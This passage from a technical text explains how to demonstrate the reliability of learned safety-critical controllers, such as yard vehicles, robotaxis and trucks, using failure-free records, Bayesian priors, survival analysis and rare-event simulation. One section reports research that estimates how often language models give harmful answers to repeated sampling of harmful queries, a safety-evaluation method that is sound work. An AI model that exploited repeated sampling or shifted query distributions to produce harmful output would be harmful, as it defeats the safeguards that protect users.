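When a limit cannot be verified before delivery, the contract can specify what happens afterwards. For example, the limit might be an average of one long silent failure a year across the fleet. A fleet that meets this limit will have four or more such failures in only about 2 percent of years, so a fourth within a year is good reason to withdraw the controller. The owner should investigate the first failure without waiting for more.

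## What failure-free operation can prove

The yard vehicle's contract allows one long silent failure per 100 vehicle-years, and the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle meets this limit. The most direct evidence is a long record without such a failure. How much it proves depends on its length and on what the developer had good reason to believe beforehand.

### The rule of three

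If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The boundary is at

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for failure rates, with hours in place of trials.

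A tester needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The yard vehicle's limit requires 1.5 million failure-free operating hours, or 300 vehicle-years, as does the fifty-hour vehicle's outage, which also happens once a century. A fleet of 100 vehicles needs three years if their failures are independent.

A vehicle that only just meets the limit will probably fail this test, because it averages three long failures in 300 vehicle-years and has only a 5 percent chance of having none. A vehicle with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes 74 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, a vehicle needs a failure rate about 1/58 of what the contract permits.

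A tester who wants to allow for one failure replaces the 3 in the formula with 4.74, so the test takes 474 vehicle-years. The tester has to choose this longer test in advance. Extending the test only after seeing a failure gives the vehicle a second chance to pass, so a vehicle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass nearly 8 percent of the time instead of 5.

### The argument about ultra-high reliability

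Two papers argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours before a system enters service: Littlewood and Strigini's paper on ultra-high dependability, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA.

The argument begins with how little a clean record reveals about the future. Suppose a tester regards every failure rate λ as equally plausible at the start. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t · e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this density, which works out as

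t / (t + s)

However long the system has run without failing, the tester can give it only a 50 percent chance of running that long again (the case s = t). The Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, raises that chance only to 71 percent.

The next premise is that the required period is much longer than any practical test. The fleet of 1,000 airliners mentioned earlier flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. After a 10,000-hour test, the formula gives the fleet about one chance in 10,000 of getting through those years without a failure.

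The argument also requires that no other evidence can make up for what failure-free operation can't prove. Careful development, good results with earlier products and mathematical proof all justify some confidence, but nobody can say how much, because nobody has a large collection of similar programs with known failure rates near one in a billion hours. Removing faults during testing doesn't help enough either, because the remaining faults are the ones that cause failures least often.

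Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours could together reach an extremely low failure rate if they failed independently. But to verify independence, a tester would have to observe the pair for about as long as a single system with the same target failure rate.

The conclusion is about what anyone can know before a system enters service. The system may well have a failure rate of one per billion hours, and decades of service may later support that claim. A critic can reject the premise about test time by testing faster than real time, or the premise about other evidence by finding a stronger source of it. Stronger evidence is harder to find for learned controllers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to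 gain assurance from a system's design, so assurance has to depend more on operating experience.

### From 275 million miles to the robotaxi records

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A standard hypothesis test would need about 5 billion miles to show that the cars are 20 percent better.

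At the time this made road testing look hopeless, but robotaxi fleets have since grown much larger than the hundred cars Kalra and Paddock imagined. By 2020, Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, according to Zhao and colleagues. By September 2025, it had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *Safety Impact* page.

Kalra and Paddock's benchmarks show which outcomes such a distance can resolve:

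| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Expected in 127 million miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 241 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 98 |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 1.4 |

With about 100 injuries expected at the human rate, even a modest improvement could be distinguished from chance. Waymo reported around 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, a difference too large to be luck. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. Reaching 275 million miles will show that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers only if there are no deaths at all. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

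These comparisons depend on the benchmark. The national figures include motorways and country roads, while robotaxis drive mainly in cities, and human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. Waymo uses benchmarks for the areas it serves, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable comparison. The crash statistics in the table also leave out failures that cause no collision, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for two minutes.

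### Starting from a stated belief

The 95 percent confidence in the rule of three means that a system whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the tested system meets the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before the test, which a Bayesian analysis expresses as a prior distribution over failure rates.

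When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends largely on the choice of prior, and an assessor can seldom justify an entire distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to justify much less. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues. Strigini and Povyakalo, among others, soon extended that work.

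In the road-testing version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and the lowest failure rate they consider credible. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that is 90 percent confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit the assessor's two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much confidence.

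For a record without failures, one can find this worst prior by reasoning. The claim is that the failure rate is below some limit p, such as the human death rate. The 90 percent goes exactly at ε, because this is the rate within the goal that makes a clean record least likely. The other 10 percent goes just above p, because this is the rate in breach of the claim that makes a clean record most likely. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem then gives

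confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

For 95 percent confidence, the required distance is

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The same formula works for the yard vehicle, with hours in place of miles. The vehicle's engineering goal in the table is a tenth of the permitted rate.

| Confidence in the goal beforehand | Robotaxi: miles without a death | Yard vehicle: vehicle-years without a long silent failure |
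|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 571 |
| 50% | 273 million | 327 |
| 90% | 69 million | 83 |
| Rule of three | 275 million | 300 |

A company needs only a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock required if it has good reasons for its confidence, but more than the full distance if its reasons are weak. No distance can support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low.

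The method requires much more driving after a failure. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion for an analysis with a uniform prior. The worst prior now puts the 90 percent probability at the floor, set at one death per million billion miles. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so a single one is strong evidence that the car is not among the good ones. The requirement would fall to 2.2 billion miles if the floor were 1,000 times higher, and nobody can measure the floor, so this part of the result deserves less trust.

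The worst prior also depends on the claim, so an assessor who reused one from a different claim would get an answer that is too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability of surviving a further period that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a failure will practically never happen, and the system then runs for t hours without one. The chance of surviving another t hours is at least 97 percent, compared with one half under a vague prior. With 50 percent initial confidence the minimum is 83 percent, and with 10 percent it is 48 percent. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on an intermediate failure rate, high enough to make a failure in the next t hours a real risk but low enough that the last t hours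 could plausibly have passed without one.

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao model an assessor who doubts this and thinks one failure may make the next more likely. If failures come in very long bursts, a program that fails in a large share of its executions can still run for a long time between bursts, so a clean record may mean that the test fell between two of them. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long failure-free test. In some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

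### When the environment changes

One objection to all such records is that a test in one yard, or over one winter, samples an operational profile that may later change.

When the operating context changes, assessors usually either reuse all the old evidence or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving it partial credit. In the paper's example, a car has driven through the winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor needs to support the claim that the failure probability in summer is at most one in 1,000.

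They conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, but their other figures imply that they can replace more. When the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. By the formula for a single environment, the same increase would take about 550 more summer scenarios. The winter record clearly has some value, but how much is uncertain.

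The 90 percent in the example comes from a count of difficult conditions, which make up 14 percent of winter scenarios and 9 percent of summer ones. That count would be persuasive if the car failed mainly in conditions that people also find difficult. But a learned controller may cope with rain and fail in the low sun of a summer evening, which is not on the list of difficult conditions.

At the depot, a new customer who stores flatbeds makes the profile worse, but much of the evidence remains valid because the contract sets a separate limit for each class of input. If the vehicle has passed 10,000 flatbeds without a long silent failure, that record still applies when flatbeds become twice as common, and the owner only has to recalculate the total with the new shares. The earlier evidence doesn't cover classes that are new to the yard, or flatbeds that have changed, for instance because the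 new customer paints them grey.

### When the software changes

Strictly, every new version of a controller starts with no operating record. If the yard vehicle's developer releases a version each quarter, a fleet of 100 accumulates only 25 vehicle-years on each. If those pass without a long failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one long failure in about eight vehicle-years, but the contract allows only one in 100. Road tests have the same problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a fatal crash may force a redesign that makes the earlier fatality data obsolete.

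An assessor can reply that the new version is probably no worse than the old. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues start with a version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that its successor is no worse, the successor needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs 19 million. At 80 percent confidence it needs around 170 million, more than twice as many as the original version.

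The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the original version needed because the company was already 90 percent confident that the original met the engineering goal. The company has said only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one, so an assessor who ignored the old version and tested the new one from scratch could not rely on the 69 million figure. Zhao and colleagues also find that a very long record for the old version can increase the miles required, because the closer to perfect the old version appears, the more room there is for the new one to be worse.

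The claim that a new version is no worse than the old one needs evidence. In a conventional program, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one function, but retraining can alter every weight in a model, and a version that handles flatbeds better may handle pedestrians worse. Testing on recorded situations can catch common regressions, but it is as limited in detecting rare ones as the original test was.

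Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a simple safety system that does not learn might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because each new version makes different mistakes for the safety system to catch.

Developers can also look at trends across versions. The 2019 paper fits growth models to 51 months of data on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's test cars. The models are useful for planning tests, but the paper warns against treating fewer disengagements as proof of greater safety. For example, as the software improves, the human driver may trust it more and fail to take over when needed.

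A more cautious way to release updates is to limit each version's use until it has built up an operating record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method of this kind called confidence bootstrapping. The company deploys a system in stages and conservatively estimates the chance of completing the next stage without a failure. The yard's owner might run a new version on five vehicles for a month before installing it on the other 95. This reduces the number of vehicles running an untested version, but it doesn't prove any sooner that the system meets the contract's limit.

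### Where the initial confidence comes from

The hardest objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that it shifts the difficulty from proving the safety claim to justifying θ, the prior confidence. A company that starts out 90 percent confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers already believes something much stronger than the claim it wants to prove.

Zhao and colleagues reply that defending one or two numbers is easier for the assessor than defending a whole distribution. They would base θ on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved to be free of dangerous faults. Simple safety systems, such as one that brings a car to a halt, may have enough predecessors for this estimate, but large driving models do not.

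Zhao and colleagues developed their cell-by-cell method partly to supply this missing confidence for learned components. But the best bound it could safely give for images was around 1 percent, which is of little use when the goal is one death in nine billion miles.

The method still makes disagreements easier to resolve. If nobody had died in 127 million miles, an assessor who began at least 83 percent confident that the cars met the engineering goal could accept that they are as safe as human drivers, but one who began at 50 percent could not. The two would know that they disagree about the evidence from before the test, not about the mileage. For a learned controller without a well-understood safety system, there is little basis for a θ above one half, and when θ is below one half the method requires at least about as much driving as the rule of three.

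### How long the next failure might last

A requirement that limits how long failures last also needs evidence about their duration. The sample size for that evidence is the number of failures, so hours of correct operation don't increase it. The yard vehicle makes 180 million decisions a year but fails only 30 times, which gives only 30 durations to measure.

Some of these durations are incomplete. If a remote operator takes over after 30 seconds, the owner knows that the failure would have lasted at least 30 seconds without help, but not how much longer. Statisticians call such a duration censored. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for using censored data. It estimates the share of failures that last longer than a given time, measured from the start of each failure. Whenever a failure ends by itself, the method multiplies the estimate by the fraction of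 failures still in progress that continue past that point. A censored failure counts as in progress until it is censored, then drops out of the calculation.

| Time | What happened | Failures in progress until then | Estimated share that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Scene cleared | 5 | 80% |
| 20 seconds | Scene cleared | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 seconds | Operator took over | 3 | 60% |
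| 60 seconds | Scene cleared | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 120 seconds | Operator took over | 1 | 30% |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 30 percent of failures last more than a minute, but it gives no information about durations beyond two minutes. An owner who discarded the two censored failures would conclude that no failure lasts more than a minute. One who treated them as ending when observation stopped would estimate the share at 20 percent.

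The method assumes that the operator's decision to step in is unrelated to how much longer the failure would have lasted. If operators step in first where the vehicle looks hopelessly stuck, the estimate is too low. The method also cannot correct for failures that nobody noticed, because they aren't in the log. Missing detail about logged failures can be similarly misleading. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records that a monitor was wrong, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

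Even a complete log of 30 failures contains little information about long ones. If only one failure in 100 exceeds a certain duration, there is a 74 percent chance that all 30 are shorter than that. Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the owner needs 299 failures to be 95 percent sure that at least one lasts longer than that, which is the rule of three again. The yard vehicle would take ten years to fail that many times.

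Assuming a shape for the distribution of durations gives an estimate sooner, but with a wide confidence interval. Suppose the 30 durations look lognormal, with a median of ten seconds and a standard deviation of 1.9 in their natural logarithms, so that the mean is about a minute. The estimate for the duration that one failure in a hundred exceeds is then 14 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 80 minutes. A yard worker with a ten-minute response time is adequate if the true value is 5 minutes, but if it is 80, the vehicle blocks a gate for more than an hour. The interval is also valid only if the durations really are lognormal, which 30 failures cannot establish.

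Extreme-value theory makes a weaker assumption. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which durations exceed a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess is more than y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how heavy its tail is. When ξ is close to zero, the tail is nearly exponential. When ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, so the variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more.

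Suppose the owner fits this distribution to the ten failures that lasted more than 30 seconds and gets a scale of 60 seconds and a shape of 0.5. The one-in-a-hundred duration is then 10 minutes. But with only ten values, the standard error of the shape is about 0.5. Shapes of 0 and 1 are both within about one standard error of the estimate, and with the same scale they give durations of 4 minutes and 33 minutes. The owner is therefore no more certain under the weaker assumption, which also reduces the number of usable failures.

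The contract avoids some of this difficulty because it limits the number of failures in each range of durations. To check the limit on safe stops of more than ten minutes, the owner only has to count those stops across the fleet, without fitting a curve. A fitted tail is most useful for planning, such as deciding how many yard workers to keep on call.

### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

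*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value methods to forecast how language models will behave on far more queries than anyone has tested. The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a harmless answer in testing may still have, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. This chance, called the query's elicitation probability p, gives more information than a single pass or fail.

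The method converts each query's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). In the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries, then extends it to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000 queries.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the tail method's forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a lognormal distribution fitted to all the scores. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, some of the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. It underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the lognormal fit. A developer could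 use such forecasts to decide where to test further, but they are too imprecise to verify a limit.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes a great many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They also showed that testing each query only once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

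Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30 percent of a set of reworded queries and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test because the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries and was split at random, so nearly every "unseen" query had other rewordings of the same original in the sample. The unseen group was also little more than twice as large as the sample, while a deployed model may receive millions of times as many queries as its developer tested. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution, but someone trying to misuse a model has a strong reason to change that distribution.

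A vehicle's controller could provide similar graded evidence if its owner recorded how close it came to failing, for example by logging the largest trailer angle in each reversing manoeuvre. Even if the angle has never exceeded the 10-degree limit, the owner could estimate how often it will from the tail of the distribution of these angles. The method works only for failures that have near misses of the same kind. If the vehicle mistakes an end-on flatbed trailer for open road, its recorded distance to the nearest obstacle will look normal until the collision.

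## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A developer can simulate the yard vehicle on many computers at once, crash it without hurting anyone, and show it more flatbeds in a day than it would meet in years of work. Developers use simulators for two purposes that people often confuse. Falsification is the search for any failure. Estimation measures the probability of failure in actual use, which is what the contract limits. A search that crashes the simulated vehicle in 95 runs out of 100 has found something to fix, but 95 percent is the search's success rate, and the vehicle's own failure rate could still be one in a million.

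Research on testing self-driving cars is mostly about falsification. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) selected 17 studies relevant to end-to-end driving systems and discussed them with 21 practitioners at a car manufacturer. Sixteen of the studies were mainly about generating critical scenarios, and only one of those also estimated a failure probability.

### The cost of plain sampling

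The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw situations from the operational profile, simulate each one and count the failures. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. After N runs, the standard error as a fraction of p is about

√((1 − p) / (N · p))

as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. For an error of 10 percent, N has to be about 100/p, which means that the tester has to see about 100 failures. If the vehicle fails once in a million situations, that takes 100 million runs.

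Simulating a complete driving system is slow. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of an autonomous truck, or about 47 seconds a run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million at the paper's assumed rental price of $1.20 an hour. A large company could pay that once, but would struggle to pay it for every scenario and every new version of the software.

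### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws situations from a different distribution Q, called the proposal, and weights each result by how much more or less common the situation is in actual use:

estimate = the average over all runs of I(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

Here P is the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

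The yard vehicle fails on one flatbed in ten, and one situation in 1,000 involves a flatbed, so its failure probability is one in 10,000. Plain sampling needs a million runs to estimate this with a 10 percent error. The tester could instead draw half the runs from the ordinary profile and make the other half flatbeds. Flatbeds are then 500 times as common as in the yard, so each one gets a weight of 0.002, while every other situation gets a weight of 2. In 1,900 runs, the vehicle meets about 950 flatbeds and fails on 95 of them. The estimate is 95 × 0.002 / 1,900, or one in 10,000, with an error of about 10 percent.

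The ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would already have to know p to build this distribution.

How far a real proposal falls short of the ideal shows in the variance of the estimate:

variance = (1/N) · (the sum of P(x)² / Q(x) over all failing inputs − p²)

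The sum becomes very large if some failing input is much rarer under Q than in actual use. Suppose the vehicle also fails half the time when a puddle reflects the floodlights, which happens in one situation in 10,000. The true failure probability is then 1.5 in 10,000. A tester who doesn't know about puddles and repeats the 1,900 runs has a 95 percent chance of seeing no puddle failure. In that case the estimate will again be about one in 10,000 with an apparent error of 10 percent, because the tester calculates the error from the same runs. In the other 5 percent of cases, at least one puddle failure occurs, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to at least 11 in 10,000.

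The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is correct. A tester who runs the test once can still get a wrong estimate. If the tester had simulated only flatbeds, even the average would be wrong, and extra runs would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

### Learning where to sample

The proposal can be learned instead of chosen by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for a simulated stretch of motorway in California, where the car under test shared the road with five others. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars. The team randomly varied the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles, and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

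They used the cross-entropy method, which repeats one step. The tester simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous few percent, and shifts the proposal so that similar runs become more common. The proposal they ended up with boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20 percent faster. The table gives their results for a driving policy that relied on laser sensors, at the strictest threshold:

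| Method | Runs used for the estimate | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

With 100,000 runs each, importance sampling's error was more than a third smaller than plain sampling's. But learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs. If the team had spent all 600,000 on plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.6, so plain sampling would have been the better choice for this one estimate. Importance sampling gains more as failures become rarer, and a tester can reuse a proposal. Reusing it on a new version of the software is risky, though, because the new version may fail in cases that the old proposal seldom samples.

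The results for a second, camera-based policy suggest that the proposal may have neglected some kinds of dangerous run, which would make the importance sampling estimates too low. At all four thresholds, importance sampling gave a lower estimate than plain sampling. At the widest gap, importance sampling estimated 19 dangerous runs per 100,000, with a standard error of 3, and plain sampling estimated 43, with a standard error of 9. The pattern could also be chance, since the four thresholds share the same runs.

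### A guarantee from a limited number of runs

Drawing some of the runs from the ordinary profile, as in the flatbed example, is known as a defensive mixture. If a share α of the runs comes from the targeted distribution and the rest from the ordinary one, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for any number of runs:

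bound = weighted average + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

They tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone whose true failure probability was about 1.37 percent. With a million runs and a β of one in a million, their bound was 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent for plain sampling. They also tested it on a car's adaptive cruise control, where the true failure probability was 0.85 percent. Neither failure would count as rare under the yard vehicle's contract.

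For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound becomes the main limit, because no proposal can shrink it. At 95 percent confidence and with half the runs drawn from the ordinary profile, it equals about 17/N. A bound of one in a million therefore takes at least 17 million runs, whereas under the rule of three, 3 million plain runs without a failure are enough. Importance sampling can thus greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a very rare failure, but with this formula it increases the number needed to guarantee an upper bound.

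### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which needs no proposal, breaks a rare failure into a series of steps that are each fairly common. A reversing trailer has to pass every smaller angle before it passes its limit of 10 degrees. If one run in ten passes a first angle, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six levels, the probability of passing the last is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

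The tester simulates a batch of ordinary manoeuvres and keeps the 10% with the largest trailer angles. The smallest angle among these becomes the first threshold. To refill the batch, the tester makes small random changes to the surviving runs, for example to the starting angle or the grip of the tyres. The tester rejects any change that brings the angle back below the threshold, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps the remaining kinds of run in the same proportions as in ordinary driving. The tester then keeps the top 10% of the new batch and repeats the process until the threshold reaches 10 degrees.

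With n independent runs at each level, each level contributes 0.9 / (0.1 · n), or 9/n, to the squared relative error, so six levels contribute 54/n. For a relative error of 10 percent, 54/n must equal 0.01, so n is 5,400 and the estimate takes about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice it takes more, because a slightly altered run resembles the one it came from. If this made each batch only as informative as an independent batch a third its size, the estimate would take about 97,000 runs.

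Testers can use a related method called splitting when the simulation itself is random, for example because pedestrians move unpredictably. Whenever a run crosses a threshold, the tester saves the simulation's state and continues from it several times with new random numbers.

Both methods need a measure that changes steadily as a run approaches failure. The trailer's angle does this, but the distance to the nearest obstacle may not if the vehicle mistakes an end-on flatbed for open road. The runs with the smallest distances could then be tight but safe passes between trailers that the vehicle detects correctly, and each new batch would contain more of these runs and fewer with flatbeds at dusk.

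Only one study in the review by Song and colleagues estimated a failure probability. It used subset simulation on traffic scenarios modelled on real recordings of cars following one another. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but scenarios with many variables remain a problem.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes it as a game in which a learning program controls the environment and treats the system under test as a black box. At every time step, the program chooses an action, such as a pedestrian's next movement or an error in a sensor reading. The simulator returns the probability of that action and whether a failure has occurred. More probable actions receive a higher reward, and a run that ends without a failure receives a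 penalty, so the program learns to cause failures with the most probable events it can.

The method comes from aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They found several categories of near mid-air collision and reported them to the developers, and their results became part of the case for certification. Koren and colleagues extended the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They found that deep reinforcement learning used less computation than the earlier search algorithm and found failures that were more likely to occur.

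Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that if the program is rewarded for probable actions, it may learn to take only those and never cause a failure. Testers usually prevent this by also rewarding the program for getting close to a collision. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used an algorithm designed for games with very sparse rewards, and found collisions with a crossing pedestrian without this additional reward.

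A controller's probability of failure depends on all the ways it can fail, so the probability of the most likely failure can be a poor estimate of it. Suppose one controller can fail in a single way, with probability one in a billion, and another can fail in a million ways, each with probability one in a trillion. A search for the most likely failure would rank the first controller as worse, although the second fails 1,000 times as often.

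In July 2026, Warner and colleagues published the first test of these methods on a commercial driving system, used in a truck developed by Torc Robotics. Some of them work for the company. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. A second method trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce dangerous sequences of errors. It caused collisions in 3.1 percent of 300 runs.

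The diffusion model found fewer collisions than stress testing, but they were more realistic. According to the study's likelihood scores, the errors that stress testing injected were hundreds of orders of magnitude less probable than those from the diffusion model. Stress testing also tended to repeat the same few patterns. Neither method's collision percentage is a failure rate for the truck, and Warner and colleagues don't convert them into one. The best available upper limit comes from plain sampling, where 2,000 runs without a collision put the probability of a collision below about one in 670 under the assumed errors. The truck's planner chooses paths by rules and numerical optimisation, so the results may not carry over to a learned controller.

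### Predicting failures from training

Testers of a learned controller can also use failures from its training, when weaker versions of the controller fail much more often than the final one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a predictor on those failures and used it to choose test situations for the final version. In tests on a simulated humanoid and simulated driving, they found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling, in minutes to hours instead of days.

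Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the idea independently on a learned braking controller that had to stop a car in front of an obstacle 100 metres away. Their predictor was a small neural network that received the starting conditions and the stage of training, and returned a probability of failure. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, simulated only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the car crashed. They also fitted a simple probability distribution, a Gaussian mixture, to the starting conditions of past failures and drew new tests from it. The table shows the average number of simulations needed to find one failure:

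| Road | Plain sampling | Predictor | Gaussian mixture | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform surface | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Patch with different grip | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The savings are large, but the first problem was easy because only the car's initial speed varied, with an average of 38 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 11. One failure in 10,738 is what one would expect if the car crashed whenever it started above about 79 miles an hour, and an engineer would try high speeds even without a predictor. Vardhan and Sztipanovits also found that the predictor's quality varied widely from one training process to another, because controllers do not improve steadily and their failures early in training may not resemble those of the final controller.

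This limitation is serious for the yard vehicle because, if its training contained almost no end-on flatbeds, the predictor also has hardly any flatbed failures to learn from. Choosing the highest-rated situations also doesn't give a failure probability. Uesato and colleagues estimated this probability by weighting the results as in importance sampling, but the estimate can be too low when the predictor fails to identify a kind of failure.

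Few examples are informative when training a program to create dangerous traffic, just as when training the controller. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this shortage by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and joining the critical ones. They reported that testing with the resulting traffic was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

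### What the simulator leaves out

All these estimates take their probabilities from the simulator's model of the world. If the model leaves out an event, P(x) is zero for that event, and it contributes nothing to the estimate. A yard simulator without flatbeds would be as misleading as a test in a yard without them, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

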